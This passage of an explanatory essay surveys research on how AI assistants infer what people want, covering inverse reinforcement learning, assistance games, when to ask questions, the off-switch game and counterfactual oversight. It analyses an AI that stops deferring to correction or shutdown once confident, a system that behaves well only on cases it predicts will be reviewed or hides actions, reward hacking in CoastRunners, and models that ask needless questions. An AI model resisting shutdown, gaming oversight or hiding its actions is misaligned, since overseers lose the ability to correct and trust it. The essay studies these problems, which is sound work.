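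But the essay also describes a smoker, Bob, for whom even that would not be enough. As with Steiner's smoker, the theory that Bob values cigarettes predicts his behaviour well. It would do so even if a fully effective treatment became available, because he thinks he would start smoking again anyway. Steinhardt and Evans still think that an AI should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. One could reasonably object that Bob does value smoking and merely wishes he didn't. Both sides agree about everything Bob does, so watching him cannot settle their disagreement.

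### Building known errors into the model

If researchers know what errors people tend to make, they can include them in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Somebody who discounts hyperbolically may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Evans and colleagues distinguish naive people, who don't foresee that they will change their minds on day 30, from sophisticated people, who foresee it and plan around it.

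Their examples take place in a small imaginary town with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes one branch, and she gives in and eats donuts. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she began, and if she had been set on the cafe, she would have kept walking. Her route makes sense if she slightly prefers the cafe and is naive, meaning that she does not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated enough to foresee it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donuts. The program calculates how well every combination of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness explains a route. It also finds that Beth might have taken her detour because she was heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

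Evans and colleagues then showed the routes to people, whose explanations of the same walk depended on what else they knew about the walker. In one experiment, 120 subjects knew that the walker was familiar with the town and had seen earlier trips to the cafe. They rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation. In another, 71 subjects saw nearly the same routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They favoured mistaken beliefs and simple preferences over temptation, as did the program.

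In a third experiment, 50 subjects saw an imaginary walker choose donuts twice and the cafe once. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the walker preferred donuts. The program of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, and 54% of the subjects also judged that the walker preferred the cafe. This is good evidence that people do not simply count choices, but weak evidence that the program found the right answer. The 54% is within the margin of error of an even split, and the test measured only agreement with the subjects' judgements, since an imaginary walker has no true preference to compare with. Evans and colleagues themselves list better ways of checking such programs as a priority.

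The approach also requires researchers to know which errors to include. Hyperbolic discounting was a good guess about Alice, but a program that models only discounting and false beliefs will attribute every other kind of error to one of these, to chance, or to what the person wants.

### Watching people in more than one situation

Another reply is that the assistant has watched Dana in too few situations. If delivery starts to cost £7.50 and her way of choosing stays the same, the three explanations in the table now make different predictions. If she mildly prefers takeaway, she will order it on 33% of evenings, and if she strongly prefers it, on 59%. If she prefers cooking, she will order takeaway on 97% of evenings, because somebody who tends to choose the worse option will choose it more often once it gets worse. Watching her for a few weeks at the higher price would help the assistant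 a lot in working out which explanation is right.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who can choose the situations a person faces can remove all uncertainty about that person's reward function, except for differences that never affect behaviour. If we add 10 to the value of everything, or count in pence instead of pounds, Dana chooses exactly as before, so no experiment can detect the change and no assistant needs to. The observer can detect other differences by changing the situation. If somebody always walks straight to one place, we can't tell whether they also like a second place on the way there, but a wall in the right position would let us find out.

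Their method begins with a knockout tournament. The observer arranges the environment so that each action leads to one of two outcomes, and Dana's choices show which she prefers. One experiment can include many such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for her favourite outcome. A second tournament finds her least favourite.

Suppose these are takeaway and no dinner. To place cooking between them, the observer offers her a choice between cooking for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance each of takeaway and no dinner. If she would rather cook, the observer raises the chance of takeaway to 75%, and if she would rather gamble, it lowers the chance to 25%. It keeps halving the range until it finds the chance at which she has no preference between cooking and the gamble. If that chance is 70%, cooking is worth 0.7 on a scale where takeaway is worth 1 and no dinner is worth 0.

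All the gambles can run at the same time, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes divided by the permitted error. For 1,000 outcomes and an error of 0.01, about ten experiments find the favourite, ten find the least favourite and seven set the values in between. But each experiment may contain hundreds of choices, and the observer needs almost complete control over what Dana's actions lead to, which Amin and Singh admit is unrealistic. They also study observers with limited control, such as an experimenter who can only move the walls of a maze. In simulated mazes with one square worth 10 and five worth 1, the best single-maze method still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5, so observing behaviour in one fixed situation can leave large errors.

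Amin and Singh assume that the person always chooses optimally. If Dana dislikes risk itself, she will choose the certain dinner too often, and the method will overestimate how much she values cooking. The method also doesn't solve the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong raise. Suppose Dana wants to avoid takeaway, wants to lose money, and reliably picks whatever she wants least. In every possible experiment, she would behave exactly like an ordinary person who wants takeaway and likes to save money. We don't believe this about Dana, but that is because of what we assume about people in general.

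Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar result for people who choose by the Boltzmann rule. Their difficulty is that somebody may take an action because they enjoy it or because of where it leads. Suppose that β is 1 and Dana cooks on half of her evenings. She may find cooking exactly as pleasant as ordering in. Or she may find it 2 units less pleasant, but cook because the leftovers are worth 2 to her the next day. For any behaviour of this kind, Cao and colleagues show that the rewards must have the form:

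reward of an action = log(probability of choosing it) ÷ β + value of the present situation − γ × expected value of the next situation

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which measures how much the future counts compared with the present, and the value of a situation is the total reward the person can expect from then on. The observer can choose any numbers for these values, and the formula will give rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly. With 100 situations and three possible actions in each, there are 300 rewards to find. The choice probabilities supply only 200 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each situation.

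If Dana's fridge breaks, she can't keep leftovers. She would still cook on half of evenings if she enjoys cooking, but on only 12% if she was doing it for the leftovers. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two environments is enough to determine all the rewards, except for a constant added to every one, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in each environment. Observing behaviour under two discount factors can also be enough, for example if the observer finds two people who want the same things but differ in patience.

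The theorem assumes that the Boltzmann rule is right, that the observer knows β, and that Dana wants the same things in both environments. An observer who doesn't know β doesn't know its sign either, and so cannot rule out that Dana wants the opposite of what the behaviour suggests. If the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated probabilities also cause large errors in the rewards.

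### Learning how people go wrong

No list of human errors will be complete, so an AI might try to learn the errors from data along with the wants. Shah and three colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to act as the planner while adjusting a reward function, until the two together reproduced the behaviour of simulated people. Without further assumptions, the learned rewards were more or less arbitrary. A system that pursued them scored about zero on average by the simulated people's true standards, about the same as if it had pursued random goals.

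They then tried two ways of adding what was missing. In the first, they assumed people are close to optimal, so they trained the network to plan perfectly before letting it adjust to the behaviour. Shah recalls that this seemed to work reasonably well. In the second, they assumed that what people want is known for half of the tasks. The AI learns from those tasks how people plan, then keeps that model of planning fixed and infers what people want in the rest.

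Shah called the second assumption unrealistic, but Filan suggested a case where it might nearly hold. Economists sometimes pay experimental subjects in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so a subject who would rather have a ticket than nothing should value two exactly twice as much as one. The experimenter therefore knows the subject's rewards in advance. This works only if the subject handles probabilities rationally, which is again an assumption about how people plan.

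Both approaches also rely on people planning in the same way across similar tasks. Shah said he could not define this precisely, because a planner that follows one rule in one room and a different rule in the next is still technically a single planner. He relied on the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions. Simplicity therefore helps to recover what people want, but only after somebody has supplied a starting point near rationality or some known wants. When researchers know little about people's biases, Shah now thinks the Boltzmann rule is a fairly sensible choice, although it treats a mistake that someone always makes as something they want.

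Some mistakes disappear as people find out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can discover about someone who is still finding out, which depends on how they learn. Suppose only that Dana's average loss from not choosing the best dinner shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which dinner is best for her by guessing that it is whatever she chose last, but it can't learn how the other dinners compare. If she settles on noodles and never orders anything else, she may like curry almost as much or be unable to stand it.

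If Dana follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β and her estimates of what she will enjoy approach the truth, the observer can recover the value of every dinner, up to a constant, from how often she chooses each one. For example, if β is 1 and she ends up ordering noodles 60% of the time, curry 30% and pizza 10%, noodles are worth log(60/30) = 0.69 more than curry and log(60/10) = 1.79 more than pizza.

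Dana's lapses make this possible, because if she always chose the best option, her choices would reveal nothing about how she values the others. The numbers are only as reliable as the assumption that she makes a mistake less often the more she would lose by it. The paper concedes that this is a poor description of people with limited powers of thought, since following the Boltzmann rule exactly would require knowing exactly how good every option was.

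### Predicting people without knowing what they want

An assistant that only has to predict behaviour avoids these difficulties. The observer in Mindermann and Armstrong's proof can predict everything the person will do before it looks for a reward function, and it still can't find the right one. The assistant can use any row of the table to forecast how often Dana will order takeaway next month. A system that acts on predicted decisions can therefore succeed even when a system that infers values fails.

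Predicting what people will do in new circumstances is harder, as with Dana's Thursday noodles. The assistant then needs a planner and a reward function that are right in combination, but it still doesn't have to separate them correctly. A model in which Dana wants to lose money and always picks what she wants least would still forecast her orders correctly.

The assistant will then predict her errors along with everything else. If Dana would rather cook but usually gives in and orders takeaway, an assistant that predicts her choices perfectly and acts on them will usually order takeaway too. Steinhardt and Evans mention proposals to avoid this by predicting what people would choose after more reflection, perhaps with expert advice or a trial of each option, on the view that such choices are closer to what people really value. This is plausible, but it is also an assumption about people's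 values, and people make carefully considered choices much less often than everyday ones, so the assistant would have fewer examples to learn from.

### Answers need interpreting too

Asking Dana what she wants would help, but the assistant would still have to assume something about how accurately she answers. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to mildly prefer takeaway or to prefer cooking but usually give in, and it cannot learn which is true by observing more ordinary evenings. If it assumes that she reports her preference correctly nine times in ten, and she says she would rather cook, the odds become 9 to 1 that she does prefer cooking.

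But the "nine times in ten" plays the same role as β did before. Speaking is also behaviour, and some process connects what Dana wants with what she says. If she reported her preference wrongly nine times in ten, the same words would give odds of 9 to 1 for takeaway. The assistant can't tell from her answers alone which kind of speaker she is. It could ask whether she tells the truth, but it would have to interpret that answer too.

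What people say often differs somewhat from what they want, though few would take seriously the idea that Dana reliably says the opposite of what she means. She may think she ought to cook and therefore say she would rather do so, and her answer may depend on how the question is worded. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an AI can't simply adopt a person's own opinion of when they are being irrational, since that opinion can shift in the same way.

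An AI can also go wrong by taking an honest answer too literally. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Mindermann and Armstrong mention, an AI with the game's score as its goal found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, and it never finished the race. The score was a sincere attempt to measure good play, and it worked well enough for boats that raced normally. To use the score safely, the AI would have needed to treat it as a rough guide that its designers had checked only against the kinds of play they had imagined.

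Asking still has advantages over watching. Language exists largely so that people can tell each other what they want, and it is easier to believe that Dana usually means what she says than that she chooses dinners by the Boltzmann rule. She can also correct a misunderstanding once she notices it. But the next view recommends that an assistant decide when a question is worth the interruption, which requires estimating how useful the answer would be. The assistant can only do this if it starts with some idea of how her answers relate to what she wants.

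## The view that an AI should ask whenever the answer is worth its cost

An assistant deciding whether a question is worth the interruption needs a model in which watching, asking and acting all serve one goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed such a model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The game gives a mathematical form to the principles that Russell, a co-author of the paper, later set out in *Human Compatible*.

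### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who share one reward function. Only the human knows this function, but the robot starts with a probability for each function the human might have. On each turn, both players see the situation, act, and receive the human's reward. The robot can therefore learn that the human wants coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself.

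In ordinary IRL, the person behaves as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this behavior teaches poorly, because someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach because the robot will act on what it learns. The robot also has a reason to ask questions.

In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then conclude that staples are worth much more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person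 loses 0.02 on the demonstration and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. Experienced users will therefore tend to give demonstrations designed to teach, which breaks the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning that they are simply doing the task well.

The paper also proves that the two players can play optimally while tracking only the current situation and the robot's probabilities. A look at Dana's spice rack, a reply and a correction all change the same probabilities, so the robot can compare watching, asking and acting by the reward it expects after each. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that Dana may need to consider these probabilities too, because they affect what the robot will do. For example, she doesn't need to explain what it already knows.

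Many systems first learn a reward function and then act on it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argue that an assistant can do better by learning while it acts. In their example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, and it doesn't know which filling she wants. Every pie needs dough, so the robot can make the dough now and ask about the filling when she is free. A robot that had to finish learning before it acted couldn't start the dough until she had answered.

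### An assistant that plays the game

Calculating the best strategy is difficult because the robot has to consider every goal the human might have and everything it might learn later. Most earlier experiments allowed only about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house in Minecraft from a plan that the assistant cannot see. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. The person and the assistant both gain a point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake.

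A standard method of learning by trial and error produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. In Laidlaw and colleagues' method, a neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, and the assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible moves. With a simulated builder, this assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the builder's own actions from 245 to 179.

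Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

These results show that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals. But the assistant could only wait, move, place blocks and break them, so it never had to decide whether to ask a question in words. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a version for language models in which each message is an action and, when the conversation ends, another model judges whether the user's task is done. An assistant trained this way would benefit from asking clarifying questions, but they leave this version for future work.

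A human and an assistant may also have to learn how to work together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for repeated games in which the human and the assistant learn separately. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have received.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose Dana tells her assistant to buy a non-refundable train ticket to Newcastle. The assistant is 90% sure she means Newcastle upon Tyne rather than Newcastle-under-Lyme. The right ticket is worth 10 to her, the wrong one −40 and no ticket 0. Interrupting her subtracts 1 from the result.

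If the assistant buys the likelier ticket without asking, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If it asks and she answers correctly, it buys the right ticket, and the value after subtracting the cost of asking is 10 − 1 = 9. The value of information is how much the answer raises the expected value before subtracting that cost, which here is 10 − 5 = 5. This is more than the cost of 1, so the assistant should ask.

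A wrong ticket is 50 worse than a right one, so each percentage point of doubt lowers the expected value of buying by 0.5. Asking lowers it by 1, as much as two points of doubt, so the assistant should stop asking once it is more than 98% sure. If Dana could return a wrong ticket and lose only 5, the gap would be 15 and the assistant could stop at about 93%. With the original numbers, if the assistant is less than 80% sure, buying a ticket without asking is worse than doing nothing, and Dana's answer is worth the full 10 she gains from a right ticket.

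Asking can be worthwhile even if the answer is sometimes wrong. Suppose Dana is only half listening and names the wrong town one time in ten. Her answer agrees with the assistant's guess with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, in which case the assistant becomes 98.8% sure and buys the ticket. If her answer contradicts the guess, the two towns become equally likely, and the assistant buys neither ticket because either would lose 15 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 40 − 1 = 6.7, which is still more than the 5 expected from buying without asking.

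If the assistant can ask only once, these less reliable answers mean it should stop asking when it is about 95% confident, rather than 98%. If it can ask again after a contradiction, and the second answer is as reliable as the first and independent of it, asking is worth about 7.4.

### Choosing the question

An assistant usually has many questions it could ask. To calculate the exact value of each, it would have to plan what it would do after every possible answer, so researchers often use simpler measures of how much an answer will narrow down the person's reward function.

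One measure of a question's value, volume removal, is how much probability the answer is guaranteed to remove from the current hypotheses. Another, information gain, is how much the answer reduces uncertainty on average, in bits. Suppose the assistant has eight equally likely hypotheses and Dana always answers correctly. A question that splits the hypotheses four and four scores higher on both measures than one that splits them seven and one. The even split always removes four hypotheses and gives 1 bit, while the uneven split may remove only one and gives 0.54 bits on average.

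Volume removal and information gain can disagree when people make mistakes. If the assistant offers Dana two identical options, she chooses each with probability 0.5 whatever she wants, so her choice halves the weight of every hypothesis. Volume removal counts this as half the weight removed, the same score it gives a useful question that splits the hypotheses evenly and that Dana answers correctly 90% of the time. Information gain is 0 bits for the pointless question and 0.53 bits for the useful one.

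An assistant can also invent test cases to find out how Dana feels about a dangerous action without taking it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, used simulated movements in their user study for this reason. A real robot arm would need a safety filter before showing people its options, and the filter would remove the bad behaviour that the robot most needs to learn about.

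Merker and colleagues wanted a robot to ask about whatever people had neglected to teach it. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee might steer it away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. An ordinary learner draws misleading conclusions about how much the distance to people matters, and uses its first few questions to correct them. Merker and colleagues' robot works out which features the lesson neglected and discards what it had concluded about those. It also assumes that objects such as an apple on the table probably don't matter. It then chooses questions by information gain, which leads it to show pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features.

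In tests where simulated people taught a robot arm in two settings, the method did 13.0% better than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. These figures are averages over 20 combinations of setting and neglected features. The largest gain in any one combination was 30.8%, after four questions.

Merker and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people, who each answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions. The robot learned better rewards when it discarded the misleading conclusions or told people which feature it was unsure about, and it learned the best rewards when it did both. But the experimenters supplied the list of neglected features, which a robot would normally have to infer, sometimes wrongly. Telling people which feature to focus on also left one participant unsure how much weight to give it against the others. In the simulations,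 when the lesson had neglected only one feature, this guidance helped at first and then made the results worse, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

### Can questions settle how to generalise?

Asking about invented cases might also help an AI learn what people want in situations nobody has faced. Suppose Dana has approved everything the assistant has done for her elderly mother. Her approvals fit both the rule "keep her mother safe" and the rule "do what her mother wants". The assistant can make up a case where the rules conflict, such as her mother wanting to keep living alone after a fall, and ask Dana about it.

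A discussion under Charlie Steiner's post *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* raised the question of how much an AI can learn by asking. One hope is that it can settle any disagreement between generalisations by asking about the cases where they differ. Each answer can halve the number of candidate rules, so 20 good questions can pick one out of a million.

The opposing claim is that the way of generalising must itself come from people. If Dana says that her mother should stay at home, the assistant must still decide whether her answer applies to a mother with dementia. It could ask about that too, but infinitely many rules will always fit the answers so far, and they will give different results in cases it has not asked about. Something other than the answers has to determine which rules the assistant considers and which it finds more plausible.

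This claim seems right, for much the same reason Mindermann and Armstrong gave about behaviour, but the questions can still help. An AI could learn from text how people usually generalise, and use questions to settle what remains. Questions help least with cases so strange that Dana has no view about them, because her answer may depend on which example the assistant happened to show her first.

### When a confident AI stops deferring

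An AI that asks only when the answer is worth the trouble will stop asking once it is confident enough. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show that similar reasoning determines whether an AI will let people switch it off. In their model, being off is worth 0, and a robot with a plan has three options. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for a human to decide whether to switch it off.

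Suppose a robot is 90% sure that its plan is good. A good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −40, so going ahead is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, as with the train ticket. If the robot waits for a human who always switches it off when the plan is bad and lets it continue when the plan is good, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot prefers to keep its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. It gains because the human's decision carries information about the plan, so it would have no such reason to allow a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning.

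People also make mistakes. The table assumes that the human makes the wrong decision with a fixed probability, whatever the plan is worth.

| Robot's confidence in its plan | Value of going ahead | The robot waits only if the human errs less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 31% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.95 | 0.4% |

A robot that is 99.9% sure would therefore ignore a human who makes one mistake in 200 decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find a similar pattern. A robot that is completely certain of its plan's value defers only to a perfectly rational human.

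Sometimes we want an AI not to defer to a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. But a robot with mistaken views about an adult would reason the same way.

On Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is unsure what people want may let them correct it, because they know something that it doesn't. But it could do even better by learning what they know and then acting on its own. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from them, it has no further reason to defer.

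If the AI has learned the right thing, this may do no harm. But its model of people could be wrong, and as the previous section explained, more observation cannot correct every such mistake. Dana's assistant assumed that β was 1.39, so three takeaways made it 98.5% sure that she valued takeaway more. If the wrong dinner were as bad as the wrong train ticket, the assistant would now stop asking. But if β was really 0.5, it should be only 82% sure. Ordering takeaway would then be worth about 0.9, not the 9.2 it expects, while asking would be worth 9.

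One reply is that people may know things about the world that the AI does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that even a robot that knew exactly what the human wanted could miss an important fact and choose a plan the human knew would be disastrous. The AI therefore has a reason to defer even when it is certain about people's values, though this reason weakens as the AI comes to know more than its supervisors.

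Another reply is to keep the AI uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, and recommends against building AI systems from models that ignore uncertainty. Designers could, for example, assign a 5% probability to the possibility that the assistant's whole model of Dana is wrong and its guesses are no better than a coin toss. The assistant's confidence about Newcastle could then never exceed 97.5%, so it would always ask.

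But the assistant would then ask about every such ticket, no matter how many it had already bought for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the general point that a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is hardly useful. Designers would also have to stop the assistant from revising the 5%, because otherwise a false model that predicted Dana's behaviour well would gain credibility with each correct prediction.

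An AI could also check whether its model fits the person's behavior. Merker and colleagues cite methods for a robot to measure how well its hypotheses explain what a person does and flag any behavior they can't explain. This should catch many ordinary mistakes, but not a mistaken model that predicts everything correctly, such as one of the rival explanations of Dana's takeaways.

These replies reduce the danger but don't remove it. The objection matters less for a household assistant, because Dana can unplug it whatever it has concluded, but it is much more serious for an AI that could prevent people from switching it off. When such an AI is confident, it expects to learn little from being corrected, so designers who want it to accept correction anyway must give it some other reason to do so.

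### How language models choose between asking and acting

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models ask only when they need to. For example, suppose a group is choosing a flat but hasn't said which of two preferences matters more. If the same flat is best either way, the model should choose it. If the answer would change the choice, the model should ask. If no flat meets the limits on rent and commuting, asking about preferences won't help, and the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits.

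OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right choice in 92.57% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have just acted. It failed 14% of those tasks, but under 1% of the tasks that needed a question or a change of limits. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same tendency, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted.

An unnecessary question is a much less serious mistake than a wrong purchase when the stakes are like those of the train ticket. But in these tasks no answer could have changed the right choice, so the value of information was zero. The wording of the prompt was partly responsible for the mistakes. On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tried prompts that specified exactly what a reply should contain and asked for supporting evidence, which raised Astra's accuracy from 92.59% to 97.59%.

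Older models often had the opposite fault and answered when they should have said they didn't have enough information. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested four of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. In one test, the models saw how someone ranked single items and had to say which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking didn't determine the answer, they nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if the other contained 20 items. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

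The difference between the two studies may come as much from the prompts as from the models. Li and colleagues gave the models the option of asking, while the basic prompts of Hosseini and colleagues did not suggest that a question might have no answer. When Hosseini and colleagues offered "there is not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice answer, the models recognised more of the undecidable cases. But in one test, Claude also began to choose that answer for questions that could be answered from the ranking.

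Asking can have another drawback, which the calculation for the train ticket did not include. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant made its recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

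People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% for the others. They also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%, and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81. Accepting more was partly reasonable, because the recommendations fitted their preferences better. But they accepted 60% of the recommendations with a mistake in an area the assistant had asked about, and only 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. Being asked about installation seems to have made people less likely to check it.

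We can add this effect to the cost of a question. If 5% of an assistant's recommendations contained such a mistake, and each mistaken one Dana accepted cost her 40, a 13-percentage-point rise in acceptance would cost her about 0.26. The assistant should still ask about Newcastle, but skip some questions whose answers are worth only slightly more than the interruption.

Assistants that remember their users can also misjudge when to ask. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 20 choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take two young children to Edinburgh by train or by plane. With neutral notes about the user in memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 0% to 3% of their answers. When the notes said the user preferred short, simple answers, they did so in 3% to 38%.

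A note that a user prefers short answers suggests that long questions will annoy her, but it isn't evidence about whether she prefers trains. Even if such a note raised the cost of asking Dana about Newcastle from 1 to 5, the assistant should still ask whenever it is less than 90% sure.

Cahyono found that the models did better if they first listed what the user needed to know, without seeing the notes about her, and then wrote a simple answer. In a test where the user also asked the model to keep things simple, this reduced the share of choices that DeepSeek V4 Pro made for the user from 60% to 15%, though the test included only one answer for each of the 20 choices.

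## The view that an accurately predicted answer can replace a given one

Dana can tell her assistant in a few seconds which Newcastle she means, but an automated trading system may make a million decisions a day, and no supervisor could answer even the small share of questions worth asking. In his Arbital essay *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano proposes that such a system predict what its supervisor would have told it to do and act on that prediction, consulting the supervisor on only a few random cases. The usual alternatives are to let the system run unsupervised, have it follow instructions, or have someone watch it and overrule it when necessary.

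### A coin before every decision

Suppose that Dana's job is to supervise the trading system. For each decision, it goes through four steps:

1. It flips a biased coin that very rarely comes up heads. Christiano suggests a probability of 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
2. It predicts what Dana would say about the decision if the coin came up heads.
3. It acts on this prediction, whichever way the coin has landed.
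4. If the coin has landed heads, it also shows Dana the details and asks what it should do. Her answer may come long after the decision.

Dana therefore never decides a trade herself, even when the system consults her. The system uses her answers to test and improve the predictions.

Without the coin, nobody could check a claim about what Dana would have said, because nobody asked her. The coin turns the claim into a conditional prediction of what she will say if it comes up heads. The system can check that prediction when the coin lands heads, just as someone who forecasts how late a train will be if it snows can check the forecast on snowy days.

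This works only if the system can't predict how the coin will land. Otherwise, it could be careful only on the cases Dana will review. If it can't, the cases she reviews are a fair sample of all the cases it meets. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains that the scheme is ordinary supervised learning (training on examples with the right answers attached), except that people supply the answers for a random subset of live cases. A system that predicts well on that subset should predict about equally well on the rest. Dana couldn't expect this if she reviewed trades only on quiet afternoons, because the trades on busy mornings might be different.

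Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, adds that the person's answer must not depend on the prediction. If Dana read on her screen that she would probably approve, she might approve because she had read it.

Christiano thinks a very good predictor might never need to consult a person, but he gives two reasons to do so sometimes. A supervisor consulted once a century might forget what she was supposed to do, and the system needs some answers to learn from, especially if it is weak. He expects this to take little human effort. For example, one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse with thousands of machines.

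At Christiano's rate, Dana reviews about ten of the million trades made each day, or 300 a month. If the system predicted all 300 of her answers correctly, we could be 95% confident that it is wrong about fewer than 1% of trades. But that could still mean up to 10,000 wrong trades a day. To show with the same confidence that it is wrong less than once in a million trades, Dana would need to review about three million trades, again with every answer predicted correctly, which would take about 820 years.

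### What the scheme could achieve

If a review takes five minutes, Dana's ten reviews take 50 minutes a day, whereas reviewing every trade would occupy more than 10,000 people full time. She can also spend much longer on each one and get advice. Christiano suggests that a whole democracy could, in principle, deliberate about the sampled cases. The system would then predict the result of careful deliberation and apply it to trades that have to happen within seconds.

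A predicted answer could therefore be better than a real one given in a hurry. Christiano proposes a test for decisions that people make quickly or under emotional pressure. Researchers would record the circumstances of some decisions and see whether a person or the AI better predicts the conclusion of a long deliberation about them. If the AI does better, he thinks the objection to automated decisions becomes much weaker. He argues that an autonomous weapon passing the test could resolve the most common human-rights concerns, although he worries more that such weapons would make killing cheaper and less risky. But the test measures only accuracy, so passing it doesn't address the objection that a machine should not make such decisions at all.

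Christiano also claims that, with a strong predictor, any failure means either that the predictor was wrong about what the person would say or that the person would have made the same mistake. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More data may improve the predictor, while a person who makes mistakes needs better information or more time. But it may be hard to tell which occurred. For example, after a trade has lost money, Dana may sincerely believe that she would never have approved it.

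A system with a weak predictor will make mistakes that Dana would have caught. Christiano argues that such a system lacks her judgment but does not have different preferences. For example, it may buy shares in a firm that uses forced labour because it fails to predict that Dana would object. A system built only to maximise profit might predict her objection perfectly and buy the shares anyway. Both purchases do the same harm. But when Dana complains, the system that tries to do what she would say learns that she objects and stops, while the profit-maximiser has no reason to stop and may have a reason to hide its next purchase.

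This defence assumes that training has produced a system that is trying to predict Dana. Training may instead produce a system with a different aim, which Dai lists among the problems that random consultations leave unsolved. Christiano accepts that any form of oversight fails if the system aims to escape it and can.

### Cases that rarely come up

Suppose that ten of the million decisions each day are about whether to buy an asset that a court has frozen. At Christiano's rate, the system would consult Dana about such a case 10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001 times a day, or once every 10,000 days (about 27 years). By then, it would have decided around 100,000 of these cases. It could get all of them wrong and still get 99.999% of its decisions right.

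Designers could make the coin come up heads more often, but the reviews soon become expensive.

| Chance of heads | Reviews a day | Working time at five minutes each | Average wait for a frozen asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 50 minutes | 27 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 83 hours | 100 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 833 hours | 10 days |

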